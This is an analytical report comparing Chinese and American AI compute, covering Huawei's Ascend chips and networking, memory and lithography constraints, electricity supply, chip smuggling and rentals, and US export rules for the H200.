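Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Nvidia's standard rack links 72 chips so that each can send data to any other at full speed, which is 0.9 TB/s in the Blackwell generation. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 links 384 chips at 0.4 TB/s each. Its newer Atlas 950 SuperPoD links up to 8,192. The SuperPoD is rated for about 17 times as many 4-bit calculations a second as a rack of Nvidia B300s.

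The thousands of chips in a SuperPoD cannot all exchange data at full speed at once, so Huawei arranges them in levels: 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods in the whole system. Data moving between pods passes through shared links, which can become congested. Huawei quotes 1 TB/s per chip for the rate at which a chip can send data into the network, but the data may arrive more slowly at the other end. Huawei does not publish the figures that would show how well distant chips communicate.

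This design suits the many current models that consist of a large number of "experts", parts of the network that each handle only some of the words. Spreading the experts over many chips leaves each chip with less to do and requires a huge number of very small messages, so the bandwidth of the links matters less. Epoch AI thinks that Huawei is most competitive in large systems, though there are too few results from real use to show how much of the gap these systems close. They also use more electricity.

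Huawei had shipped more than 1,000 of its systems of linked chips to over 370 customers by September 2026, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). David Wang, Huawei's rotating chairman, did not say how many chips the systems held, but if each were a full CloudMatrix 384, the total would be about 384,000. Wang said Huawei's largest clusters could support a million processors, but one cluster of that size would take two-thirds of the company's 2026 output.

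Huawei's network hardware may also depend on Taiwan. Patel and colleagues believed that Huawei was getting its switch chips from TSMC through shell companies, which left more of SMIC's capacity free for Ascend chips.

### Software and the developers who use it

Two chips with the same specifications can perform very differently, depending on the software. On one Nvidia system, switching inference programs raised output from 1,920 to 9,228 tokens a second per chip.

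Most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, dates from 2018 and is much harder to work with. Huawei's 910C chip is rated at about 80% of the speed of Nvidia's H100, but McGuire cites DeepSeek researchers who found that it performed only 60% as well.

Huawei is trying to win developers over. It has made all of CANN open source, and it designed the 950 to run code in a style closer to CUDA's. But Wang counted only 5,270 monthly active developers on its AI chips. Chinese labs have a strong reason to improve the software, since they cannot easily buy anything else. As they use the Ascend more, they will find faults that Huawei can fix, which is how Nvidia improved CUDA. Epoch AI judges that this process has only begun and that CANN is still years behind CUDA.

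*China's AI labs race to build custom AI chips* (Li, 2026) reports that leading Chinese model developers are designing their own chips, partly because of Huawei's limited capacity and software. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence has built FlagOS, which lets a model run on 35 different chips from 21 makers and could spare developers from rewriting their code for each one. However, new chip designs don't increase China's supply of memory.

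### Models trained on Chinese chips

Training is a harder test than inference because thousands of chips have to work together for weeks. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia chips.

Other developers have since succeeded. iNews24, a South Korean news site, relays several cases from China's state-run *Global Times*. In June 2026 the delivery company Meituan finished training LongCat 2.0 on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. In December China Telecom released a preview of Xing 4.1, a model with 285 billion parameters. The company used 8,192 Ascend 910Cs and Huawei's MindSpore software throughout, and got 15 to 30% more work out of the chips by fitting the model's design to them. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has also completed the first and largest stage of training for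 its Seed-OSS model on Chinese chips.

These runs show that the hardware and software can now train models, but the runs are small by American standards. China Telecom's 8,192 chips amount to about 6,500 H100-equivalents, compared with the 1.7 million that OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Meituan's 50,000 accelerators would amount to about 40,000 H100-equivalents if they were as fast as the 910C. None of the three models was among the closest to the American frontier in the comparisons above.

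Success in training has not ended the shortage either. Yan Junjie, the founder of MiniMax, said in December that a lack of compute was the biggest constraint on developing the company's M4 model, and he rated the result 50 out of 100.

### Epoch AI's production model

Epoch AI estimates Huawei's chip output by working out how much of each kind of memory the company can get, and then how many chips that memory can equip. The last column of this table converts the chips to H100 equivalents, counting a 950 as about half an H100 and a 910C as about 0.8.

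| Chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, from the stockpile or smuggled | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

A third of the chips use foreign memory, and those chips provide more than 40% of the compute. Much of that contribution will disappear once the stockpile is gone.

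Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips in 2026, worth 23 million H100-equivalents. That is 3.9 times as many chips as Huawei. The average Nvidia chip is worth 3.9 H100s and the average Huawei chip 0.59, so each Nvidia chip is 6.6 times as powerful. Multiplying the two gives

3.9 × 6.6 ≈ 26

The gap is smaller per dollar. Huawei's 950DT might cost $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 $40,000, though Huawei's price is a guess. At those prices, the B300 provides 3.4 times as much computing power per dollar as the 950DT, but the same memory bandwidth per dollar.

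These estimates cover only Huawei and Nvidia. If Huawei accounts for 80% of Chinese output, China's total is about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. The American total is also larger than Nvidia's, because Google and Amazon design chips too.

Other forecasts of Huawei's output vary widely. RCR Wireless' *Huawei to double output of Ascend AI chips*, citing Bloomberg, reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make up to 1.6 million dies in 2026, enough for about 800,000 chips with two dies each. Patel and colleagues thought at the time that it could not make even a million without more foreign HBM. They had dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for the leading models, but the 950PR, which makes up half of Epoch's total, seems to use it. More recently, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million.

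These differences affect the conclusion less than one might expect. McGuire estimated that Huawei's compute in 2026 would be under 3% of Nvidia's if it made one million chips, and about 4% if it made two million. Even at the top of Epoch's uncertainty range, Huawei reaches only 6%. The two studies are not independent, because McGuire used some of the same sources as Epoch, including both companies' roadmaps.

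Epoch AI then looked ahead, first with Chinese HBM as Huawei's only supply and then under assumptions that favour Huawei.

| Assumption | Year | Huawei's output in H100-equivalents | Compared with Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese HBM only | 2028 | about 1 million | about 1% |
| Ten times as much smuggled HBM as Chinese HBM | 2028 | about 11 million | about 11% |
| Very fast growth in Chinese HBM | 2030 | 12–18 million | 12–18% of Nvidia's 2028 output |

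The smuggling case tests the conclusion, and nobody expects it to happen. Even at a low price, the memory would cost more than $40 billion. The 2030 case assumes that China starts 2 million memory wafers a month, well above the 1.4 million in an estimate Epoch cites, and uses 30% of them for HBM. It also compares Huawei's output in 2030 with Nvidia's in 2028. If Nvidia grew as fast from 2028 to 2030 as Epoch expects it to grow from 2026 to 2028, Huawei's share would be only 3 or 4%.

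China has more compute today than its own factories could have supplied, because it has also imported chips. If compute grows 3.3-fold a year, the simple formula for a lead in time gives 2.2 years for the ownership ratio of 14 to 1 and 2.7 years for 26 to 1. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, Nvidia's advantage over it in 2028 would be 100 to 1, or nearly four years. The chip gap would therefore widen for some time if American controls cut off every foreign source. The lead in models would probably remain shorter, for the reasons given earlier.

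### Why the limit moves from memory to the chips

As long as high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the scarcest part, the total computing power of the chips a company makes equals the gigabytes of usable HBM it gets times the computing power it pairs with each gigabyte. Epoch AI breaks Nvidia's advantage over Huawei into these two factors, counting only the Huawei Ascend chips that use Chinese HBM.

| Nvidia's advantage in | 2026 | 2028 |
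|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Compute per gigabyte | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total compute | about 200 times | about 100 times |

In 2026 Huawei's main problem is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). By 2028 the Chinese memory maker CXMT has many more production lines and wastes less of its output, so the part of Huawei's gap with Nvidia that comes from memory supply shrinks to less than a sixth of its 2026 size. Meanwhile, Nvidia moves to its Rubin Ultra chip, which Epoch expects to do nine times as much calculation per gigabyte of memory as Huawei's chips of that year. Because China's chips fall further behind Nvidia's, China loses more than half of the benefit of its improved memory supply.

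Huawei could respond by putting less HBM on each chip, so that the same supply equips more chips. Nvidia may do this with Rubin Ultra because HBM is scarce everywhere. Huawei would then need more dies, and SMIC's capacity to make them could again limit production.

### Reasons to expect more from Huawei

SemiAnalysis's high estimates of SMIC's capacity are consistent with Epoch's forecast, because they cover dies, and both groups think memory is scarcer. Patel and colleagues calculated that Huawei could have made over 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough HBM for every die. That would have been about 4 million H100-equivalents, or 17% of Nvidia's output. They also argued that China could make tens of millions of HBM stacks a year with less than half of CXMT's wafers, once it had the tools to convert ordinary memory lines. Beijing could order the switch, though it would leave less ordinary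 memory for phones and computers. Converting those lines is probably the quickest way for China to beat Epoch's forecast.

The gap also looks smaller in memory bandwidth, which often limits inference. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei relied only on Chinese HBM, it would have 1.4% of Nvidia's total bandwidth in 2026 and 3.2% in 2028. The 2028 gap of 32 to 1 is a third of the gap in computing power. If China mainly wants to run models, it could therefore get more from its chips than their H100-equivalents suggest, though it would still have far fewer chips.

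In September 2026 Huawei moved up the release of its next Ascend AI chips. *2026华为全联接大会* (杨, 2026) reports that the 960DT will now arrive in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned, and the 960PR in the third quarter, one quarter earlier. The 970 should follow in 2028 and the 980 in 2029. *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* (Shilov, 2026) reports that the 960PR will do 4-bit calculations twice as fast as expected.

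The earlier dates help Huawei less than they seem to. Its new system of 4,096 Ascend 960s does 8 exaflops (8 billion billion calculations a second) at 8-bit precision, or about 2 petaflops per chip. *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined*, from Tom's Hardware, lists the same speed per chip in Huawei's 2025 plan. In that plan, the 960 was twice as fast as the 950DT but also had twice the memory, 288 GB instead of 144 GB. As long as memory supply limits production, Huawei could make only half as many 960s as 950DTs, so its total 8-bit computing power would stay the same.

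The gain in 4-bit speed is more useful, because developers are moving to lower precision to get more out of each chip. H100-equivalents do not reflect this gain because they are based on 8-bit speed. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), Epoch's summary of its research, accounts for Huawei's new roadmap, which aims for a sevenfold improvement over two generations, up from fourfold in the older plan. If the sevenfold gain applies to 4-bit work, the 970 would reach about 14 petaflops in 2028, roughly the speed of the B300 that Nvidia already sells. Somala and Bye still expect Huawei to be around four years behind Nvidia in 2030.

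When Huawei announced its new chips, it also admitted that supply could not keep up (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*).

Huawei's long-term plan is to stack processor dies, which it calls LogicFolding. Two layers of older transistors can fit nearly as many into a given area as one layer of much newer ones, and signals travel a shorter distance. Huawei reports that its first phone chip to use LogicFolding, in 2026, has 54% more transistors per square millimetre than its predecessor. By 2031 it hopes to match the density of a 1.4-nanometre manufacturing process, which TSMC plans to reach in 2029.

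Stacking is much harder with large AI chips than with phone processors. If a manufacturer bonds dies before it knows which ones work, a two-layer stack works only if both dies are good. At the defect rate in Epoch's example, about half of two-layer stacks of phone processors would work, but only about 1% of stacks of 800 mm² dies would. Large AI chips also produce far more heat. Huawei does not plan to use the technique in its Ascend AI chips until 2030. Nvidia reportedly will use it two years earlier, in its Feynman generation, and with denser dies. China can import most of the machines for two-layer stacking, so Huawei's plan is credible, but the technique cannot help Huawei catch up before 2030.

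### Chinese lithography

SMIC's transistors are less dense than TSMC's mainly because China depends on foreign lithography machines. China has made more progress with other tools. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) reports that Chinese firms now sell more equipment for etching and depositing layers than the American company KLA, but that their target for DUV lithography machines is five a year, while ASML makes 130. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) reported in July that production of these machines had begun. They would give SMIC some protection if ASML stopped selling to it, but at five a year they would take a long time to replace ASML's. They would not let SMIC print finer features, because they can do only what its imported machines already do.

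EUV would make a bigger difference. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a Chinese team had built a prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen, partly from components of older ASML machines. According to TrendForce's (2025) summary of the report, the team finished the machine early in 2025 and it produced EUV light, but it had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. The mirrors that focus the light are one of the hardest parts. Only the German company Zeiss can make them precisely enough, according to TechRepublic's *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project'*.

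In October 2026 the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex showed a prototype extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light source with an output of 15 watts, far below what commercial production needs. The company says that 90% of the components are Chinese and that it can bring the source to market in three to five years. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) names power and long-term stability as the main obstacles.

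Experts interviewed for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubted that China could develop a viable EUV machine within ten years. Ahn Jin-ho, who studies EUV at Hanyang University in Seoul, suspected that Beijing was publicising the work partly to persuade Washington that US restrictions were pointless. Ahn also recalled that China had announced an older type of lithography machine years earlier but had not, as far as Ahn knew, used it in mass production. These doubts are compatible with a first working chip by 2030, because a laboratory can make a few chips on a machine that is much too slow or unreliable for a factory.

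A reliable EUV machine would let SMIC print in one exposure patterns that now take several, and move to denser processes that would be uneconomical with DUV. If this doubled the compute on each chip, and Huawei could make use of it with the same memory, Epoch's optimistic case for 2030 would rise from 12–18 million H100-equivalents to 24–36 million. That is only a quarter to a third of Nvidia's expected output in 2028. SMIC would also need many machines and time to learn to use them, so even if the prototype makes its first chips in 2030, large-scale production would come some years later.

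## Whether cheap electricity can make up for weaker chips

China generates far more electricity than the United States and is adding to its supply much faster. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) reports that OpenAI has warned Washington that this "electron gap" threatens America's lead in AI, and that Elon Musk has predicted China will far exceed the rest of the world in computing power, partly because of its electricity supply. OpenAI has an interest in giving this warning because it needs a great deal of electricity and wants new power plants approved faster. *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals* (Li, 2026), published in China's state-run *Global Times*, makes the same argument, calling electricity Washington's weak point.

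Two things limit the computing power of a data centre. Its chips can do only so many calculations a second, and its electricity supply can run only so many chips. The usable compute is the smaller of the two:

C = min(N × c, P × e)

where N is the number of chips, c the computing power of each, P the available electrical power and e the computing power that the chips deliver per watt. When N × c is smaller, extra electricity adds nothing. When P × e is smaller, extra chips stay switched off.

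Processors use only about 40% of the electricity in an AI data centre, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Memory, networking and cooling use much of the rest, so comparing whole systems makes more sense than comparing single chips.

### Electricity supply and the grid

China's total generating capacity reached 3,890 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2025, 16.1% more than a year earlier, according to official figures in pv magazine India's *China adds 315 GW of solar in 2025* (2026). The table's figure for Chinese additions comes from Webull's *Electricity consumption is expected to increase by 5%-6% year-on-year in 2026*, and its figures for American additions come from the EIA's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Weakest Link* gives the electricity use of data centres. For *The Chinese AI Infrastructure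 Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) counted data-centre capacity building by building for SemiAnalysis, which sells the data.

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity generated, 2025 | 10.6 trillion kWh | about 4.4 trillion kWh |
| Capacity added, 2025 | 550 GW | 53 GW |
| Capacity planned | 1,500 GW from 2026 to 2030 | 86 GW in 2026 |
| Electricity used by data centres, 2024 | 140 billion kWh | 184–231 billion kWh |
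| Data-centre capacity, 2026 | over 24 GW | 56 GW |

The ten-to-one ratio in added capacity overstates China's advantage. Wind and solar made up about 80% of the Chinese additions, and they produce their rated power only part of the time. The American figure also leaves out small installations such as rooftop panels. Growth in electricity use is a better measure. China used 10.4 trillion kWh in 2025, 5% more than in 2024, according to Xinhua's *China's power consumption hits 10-trln-kWh milestone in 2025* (2026). That increase equals 57 GW running day and night. The world's AI data centres had a total capacity of about 30 GW at the end of 2025.

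Connecting a data centre to the American grid can take years, because the grid operator must first study how it would change the flow of power and whether lines need upgrading. New power plants wait in a similar queue. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* reports that the median wait for a plant rose from less than 20 months in 2005 to 55 months more recently. New transmission lines take four to eight years in advanced economies, according to an International Energy Agency estimate that Yew and Wen cite, and waiting times for critical grid parts have doubled in three years. Energy Connects' *China Ramps Up Energy Boom Flagged by Musk*, a Bloomberg story, calls grid connection "a non-issue in China" for new data centres.

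### How fast each country builds

Everlyn and colleagues found that Chinese companies routinely finish 100-megawatt (MW) data centres in under 12 months. But the largest American sites have gone up at least as fast. At Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Memphis, land clearing began in February 2025. The site had 239 MW of computing equipment running by October and 946 MW by June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. Huawei began clearing land for its flagship campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, in October 2023. The first building there was working in June 2025, and an estimated 170 MW was running by August 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*.

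These two sites give no evidence that China's faster grid connections have let it build large AI sites sooner. But two sites are a small sample, SpaceX started with an existing building, and Huawei may have had less reason to hurry because it was short of chips.

### How much extra power Chinese chips need

*Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) compares the Huawei system of that name, which uses Ascend 910C chips, with Nvidia's 72-chip rack, the GB200 NVL72. The Huawei system draws about 560 kilowatts (kW), according to heise online's *Huawei competes against Nvidia with many chips*. Patel and colleagues put its power draw at 4.1 times the Nvidia rack's. A petaflop in this table is a million billion calculations a second on 16-bit numbers.

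| System | Chips | Computing power | Electrical power | Petaflops per kW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 300 petaflops | 560 kW | 0.54 |
| Nvidia GB200 NVL72 | 72 | 180 petaflops | about 137 kW | 1.31 |

The Nvidia rack therefore does about 2.5 times as much computing per watt as the CloudMatrix system. Suppose an American company has a cluster of 1,000 such racks, which deliver 180,000 petaflops and draw 137 MW. To match it, a Chinese company would need 600 CloudMatrix systems, which would draw 336 MW, or 199 MW more. It would also need 230,400 Ascend chips to match the cluster's 72,000 Nvidia chips.

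How much extra power weaker chips need depends on the workload. Huawei's system uses 1.9 times as much power as Nvidia's for the same memory bandwidth, so its disadvantage is smaller in inference limited by memory bandwidth.

Estimates for real sites give the same ratio. For *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), Cottier and Bye of Epoch AI used the size of the cooling equipment in satellite images to estimate how much power the Horinger buildings could use, and Huawei's sales to infer which chips were probably inside. They estimated that the site has 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000, or about 480 per megawatt. Colossus 2 has 1.11 million, or about 1,180 per megawatt, again 2.5 times as many. This is only a weak check on the first calculation, because Cottier and Bye inferred the number of chips from the power supply.

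At Horinger's efficiency, a Chinese copy of Colossus 2 would need 2.3 GW for its computing equipment instead of 0.95 GW, before cooling and other overheads, which add roughly 20 to 40% at either site. The difference is 1.4 GW, and China's electricity use grew by that much about every nine days in 2025. But the copy would also need nearly 1.5 million Ascend 910Cs, and Huawei had sold only 907,000 in total by the end of March 2026.

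The difference in efficiency is likely to grow. Epoch expects Horinger's next building, due in early 2028, to use the newer Ascend 950 and add 37,000 H100-equivalents on 135 MW. That is about 270 per megawatt, less than a quarter of Colossus 2's current figure. Nvidia claims that its new Rubin chips deliver 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of the Blackwell chips at Colossus 2. If that held for H100-equivalents, an Ascend 950 building would need about 23 times as much electricity as a Rubin building for the same computing. Nvidia has probably chosen a workload that favours Rubin, so the real ratio may be much lower.

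Cheap electricity doesn't make up for this in cost either. A system that uses 2.5 times as much electricity per calculation has a lower electricity bill only if the price per kilowatt-hour is less than 40% of the American price. Electricity is also a small part of the total cost. Colossus 2 cost about $35.8 billion to build and equip, or $7.2 billion a year spread over five years. Its electricity would cost about $0.9 billion a year at full load, with 40% extra for cooling and an assumed price of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour.

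### What China gains from abundant power

In the formula, N × c limits China's compute. Huawei's expected output for 2026, 880,000 H100-equivalents, is less compute than Colossus 2 alone has. Running all of it would take 1.8 GW at the efficiency of Horinger today, or 3.2 GW at that of the Ascend 950 building. With a generous allowance for cooling, the range is 2.6 to 4.5 GW. Huawei would have to make more than twelve times as many chips before a year's output used up a year's growth in China's electricity supply.

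Chinese companies behave as though they lack chips. Huawei has put off selling its AI chips abroad because it cannot meet demand at home (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). Everlyn and colleagues found that many data centres in China are empty despite a shortage of AI capacity, partly because developers built many of them for smaller customers before the AI boom. Chinese cloud companies are also renting more data-centre space abroad, which would make little sense if they mainly needed electricity.

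Plentiful power suits Huawei's strategy of linking many weaker chips, because the company can accept the electricity bill for their power-hungry optical connections. Patel and colleagues described China as short of silicon but not of power. But the strategy takes more than three Ascends to replace one Nvidia chip, so it uses more of the chips China lacks as well as more electricity.

China's advantage in electricity would become important if it had many more chips. Chris Miller, a historian of the semiconductor industry, calls energy the input to AI in which the United States is least competitive. Ostrovsky (2026), in *6 Graphs That Show Where the U.S. Leads China on AI*, adds that China's ready supply of electricity could become critical if Washington relaxes its export controls or Chinese factories produce more chips. In Epoch's most optimistic case for 2030, Huawei makes the equivalent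 of 12 to 18 million H100s in one year. At Horinger's present efficiency, those chips would need 25 to 38 GW before cooling, about as much as all the world's AI data centres combined at the end of 2025. China could probably supply that much in a year, which the United States would find very hard.

Some Chinese companies are already planning for larger supplies. DeepSeek intends to open a data centre of about 1 GW in Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia, in late 2027 or early 2028, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. A government programme is steering computing to western regions like this one, where electricity is cheaper. Filling the site with Ascend chips would take between a fifth and a half of the computing power Huawei will produce in 2026.

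### Whether power has slowed American companies

American companies get round the grid mainly by generating their own electricity. For Colossus 2, Musk's company xAI installed gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get approval faster, and added batteries beside the data centre. By June 2026 the turbines could power about 900 MW of computing equipment. Because electricity is a small part of the cost, a company can pay much more than the grid price and still be better off if it gets its chips running a year earlier.

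Companies can also spread computing work over several sites. Epoch has outlined a 10 GW training run divided among a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, though it expects developers to build single sites of several gigawatts first. Other companies are looking abroad, especially to the Persian Gulf, which has energy and money but also political risks. In April 2026 Epoch judged that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow the expansion of data centres but probably wouldn't derail it.

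Grid problems caused trouble for data centres in 2026, but the largest sites kept growing. Energy Connects reported in February that some utilities were telling data centres to expect to wait years, and that grid faults had disconnected some data centres in northern Virginia, a major centre of the industry. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* listed the site that Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle first in November, with 1,037 MW. OpenAI's site in Abilene had grown from about 300 MW in April to 824 MW.

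Since mid-2024, the record for electrical power at a single site has doubled every ten months, or grown 2.3-fold a year. Epoch AI found that the record for computing power has doubled every seven months, or grown 3.3-fold a year. Computing per watt at the record sites must therefore have improved by a little over 40% a year, close to Epoch's separate estimate for AI hardware in general. Better chips have supplied part of the growth in computing power without new power plants.

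So problems getting power have delayed some projects but haven't visibly slowed the American build-out as a whole. But these records come from the richest companies, which can best afford turbines and batteries. They also don't show how much more everyone would have built with quick grid connections.

Powering American data centres will be harder over the next few years. Anthropic predicted in 2025 that American AI would need at least 50 GW by 2028, a tenth of the country's average generation. It was arguing for faster permits, so it had a reason to pick a high number. IEEE ComSoc's *China vs U.S* cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that American data centres could be 44 GW short of the power they need within three years. Most of the 86 GW that American developers plan to add in 2026 is solar power and batteries. If solar panels average a quarter of their rated output and wind turbines a third,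 the new solar and wind plants will supply only about 15 GW on average.

Even if American computing power stopped growing, the United States would keep its lead for years. If the world had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with 72% in the United States and 10% in China, the gap was about 12 million. Chinese factories will produce about 1.1 million in 2026. At that rate, they would need 11 years to close the gap if the American total stayed the same. If their output doubled every year, they would need less than four. A power shortage in the United States would therefore help China much more if China had also solved its chip problem. American companies would have time to build elsewhere, and they could still add computing power without using more electricity by replacing old chips with more efficient ones.

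## American chips in Chinese hands, and what happens when they are cut off

Chinese companies buy some American chips under licence and others through subsidiaries abroad, rent capacity in foreign data centres, and buy from smugglers. In 2026 the US government reopened licensed sales of one older generation of chips and then tried to close the overseas routes.

### How much compute comes through each channel

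The figures below for past licensed sales and smuggling come from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), and the range for rentals comes from King. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to October 25, or about 80,000 chips at an assumed price of $30,000 each. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) gives the number waiting in Hong Kong. An H200 has the same rated speed as an H100, so each H200 counts as one H100-equivalent.

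| Channel | H100-equivalents | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed H20s | about 220,000 | 2024 to April 2025 |
| Licensed H200s and similar chips | about 80,000 | one quarter, to October 2026 |
| H200s waiting in Hong Kong | about 600,000 | November 2026 |
| Rented from cloud companies | 670,000 to 9 million, probably near the bottom | to early 2026 |
| Smuggled | 290,000 to 1.6 million, median 660,000 | to the end of 2025 |

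For scale, Huawei's total output in 2026 is about 880,000. Adding up the rows would be misleading, because they cover different periods and some of the chips in Hong Kong may be among those Nvidia sold that quarter.

Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within earlier American export limits. China spent almost $18 billion on H20s, or about $80,000 per H100-equivalent, more than twice the release price of an H100. Part of the explanation for the price is that the H20 has fast memory, which makes it better at running models than its rated speed suggests.

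Purchases by foreign subsidiaries are harder to estimate, since neither Epoch AI nor King counts them separately. In the best-known accusation, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, wrote in July 2026 that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell-generation chip that Chinese firms may not buy. He added that Moonshot had also used GB300s in Thailand, probably to train its models. Neither Moonshot nor Nvidia responded to requests for comment, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026).

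Until November 2026, Chinese companies could legally rent chips that they could not buy. In one $1.2 billion deal, Tencent rented 15,000 Blackwell B200s from a Japanese cloud company (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). A B200 provides about as much compute as 2.5 H100s, so this contract gave Tencent roughly as much compute as the 50,000 Chinese accelerators on which Meituan trained LongCat 2.0. Chinese customers have reserved much of the new capacity in Southeast Asia for five to seven years.

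King's range for rentals is so wide because cloud companies don't publish the nationality of their customers. For the upper limit, King started with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 and subtracted those in China, those whose owners don't rent them out, and those American frontier labs were using. About 9 million remained, and nobody thinks Chinese companies were renting all of them. The lower limit adds up the deals that journalists have reported. A simulation by analysts at the newsletter ChinaTalk gave about 1 million, which supports a figure near the lower limit.

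Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways and blended the results. The first estimate starts from indictments and press investigations, which together allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled. Epoch removed a share for false or exaggerated allegations, then allowed for undetected smuggling, guessing that about a quarter of all smuggling is detected. This gave 530,000. The second estimate multiplies the number of dealers in China by the volume each sells, which gave 700,000.

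Two cases make up almost 90% of the alleged total. In one, American prosecutors accuse several employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported about 50,000 more Nvidia chips than Nvidia could find in Megaspeed's data centres. Epoch AI warned in April that most of the allegations were still unproven. If the allegations in either case were wrong, the first estimate would drop considerably.

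Customs records offer a partial check. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The difference is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. At the prices in the Supermicro case, that would be about 180,000 H100-equivalents, more than a quarter of the median estimate. But two countries' trade records often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods only passing through a port.

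SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, according to a news summary, AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). At the efficiency of SpaceX's Colossus 2, that would be about 1.8 million H100-equivalents, slightly above the top of Epoch's range. The two estimates may still be compatible, because SemiAnalysis published its figure in December 2026 and older chips do less computing per watt.

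C4ADS (2026), a group that investigates illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips add a negligible amount of computing power, but the purchases matter because most of the institutions had ties to the government and the defence industry.

### The January rule on the H200

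Until January 2026, American officials' default was to refuse licences to sell advanced AI chips to China. Since January 15, they have judged applications case by case for chips below two limits, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. The chip's memory bandwidth must be under 6.5 TB/s, and its total processing performance (TPP) must be under 21,000. TPP is the number of trillions of operations the chip does per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. The H200 qualifies for case-by-case review with a TPP of about 15,800, but the B200 doesn't because its TPP is 2.5 times as high.

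The seller has to certify that the sale will not delay any American customer's order. For any one product, it may send China no more than half as much computing power as it ships to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test each shipment, and the buyer has to screen anyone who will use the chips remotely. On the same day, President Trump imposed a 25% tariff on such chips when they pass through the United States on their way abroad, which gives the government a share of the revenue.

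The Institute for Progress (2026), a Washington think tank that favours tight controls, estimated in March that the rule could allow the sale of up to a million chips. Together, these would have about four times the computing power of the chips it expected China to make that year. Epoch AI's later estimates imply Chinese output of about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, which would roughly equal the computing power of the licensed sales, though many of the Chinese chips contain foreign memory. On either estimate, licensed sales could have at least roughly doubled China's supply of new compute.

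### Beijing's reluctance to buy

China took far fewer chips than the rule allowed, mainly because Beijing restricted imports. It had done the same with the H20 after Washington lifted its own restrictions on that chip in July 2025. By November 2025 Beijing had banned chips from American makers to promote Chinese ones, according to *China's AI Chip Industry Takes Root*.

The US and Chinese governments gave Chinese companies contradictory instructions about Nvidia's H200 chips. Washington required buyers to use the chips inside China, while Beijing told them to keep Nvidia hardware for their operations abroad. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports that Nvidia had licences and orders in the spring but had not delivered any H200s.

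In August Beijing allowed the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that the US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips and that most of them had to stay outside the mainland. Hong Kong may satisfy both countries' rules, because American export law treats it as part of China but it is not on the mainland.

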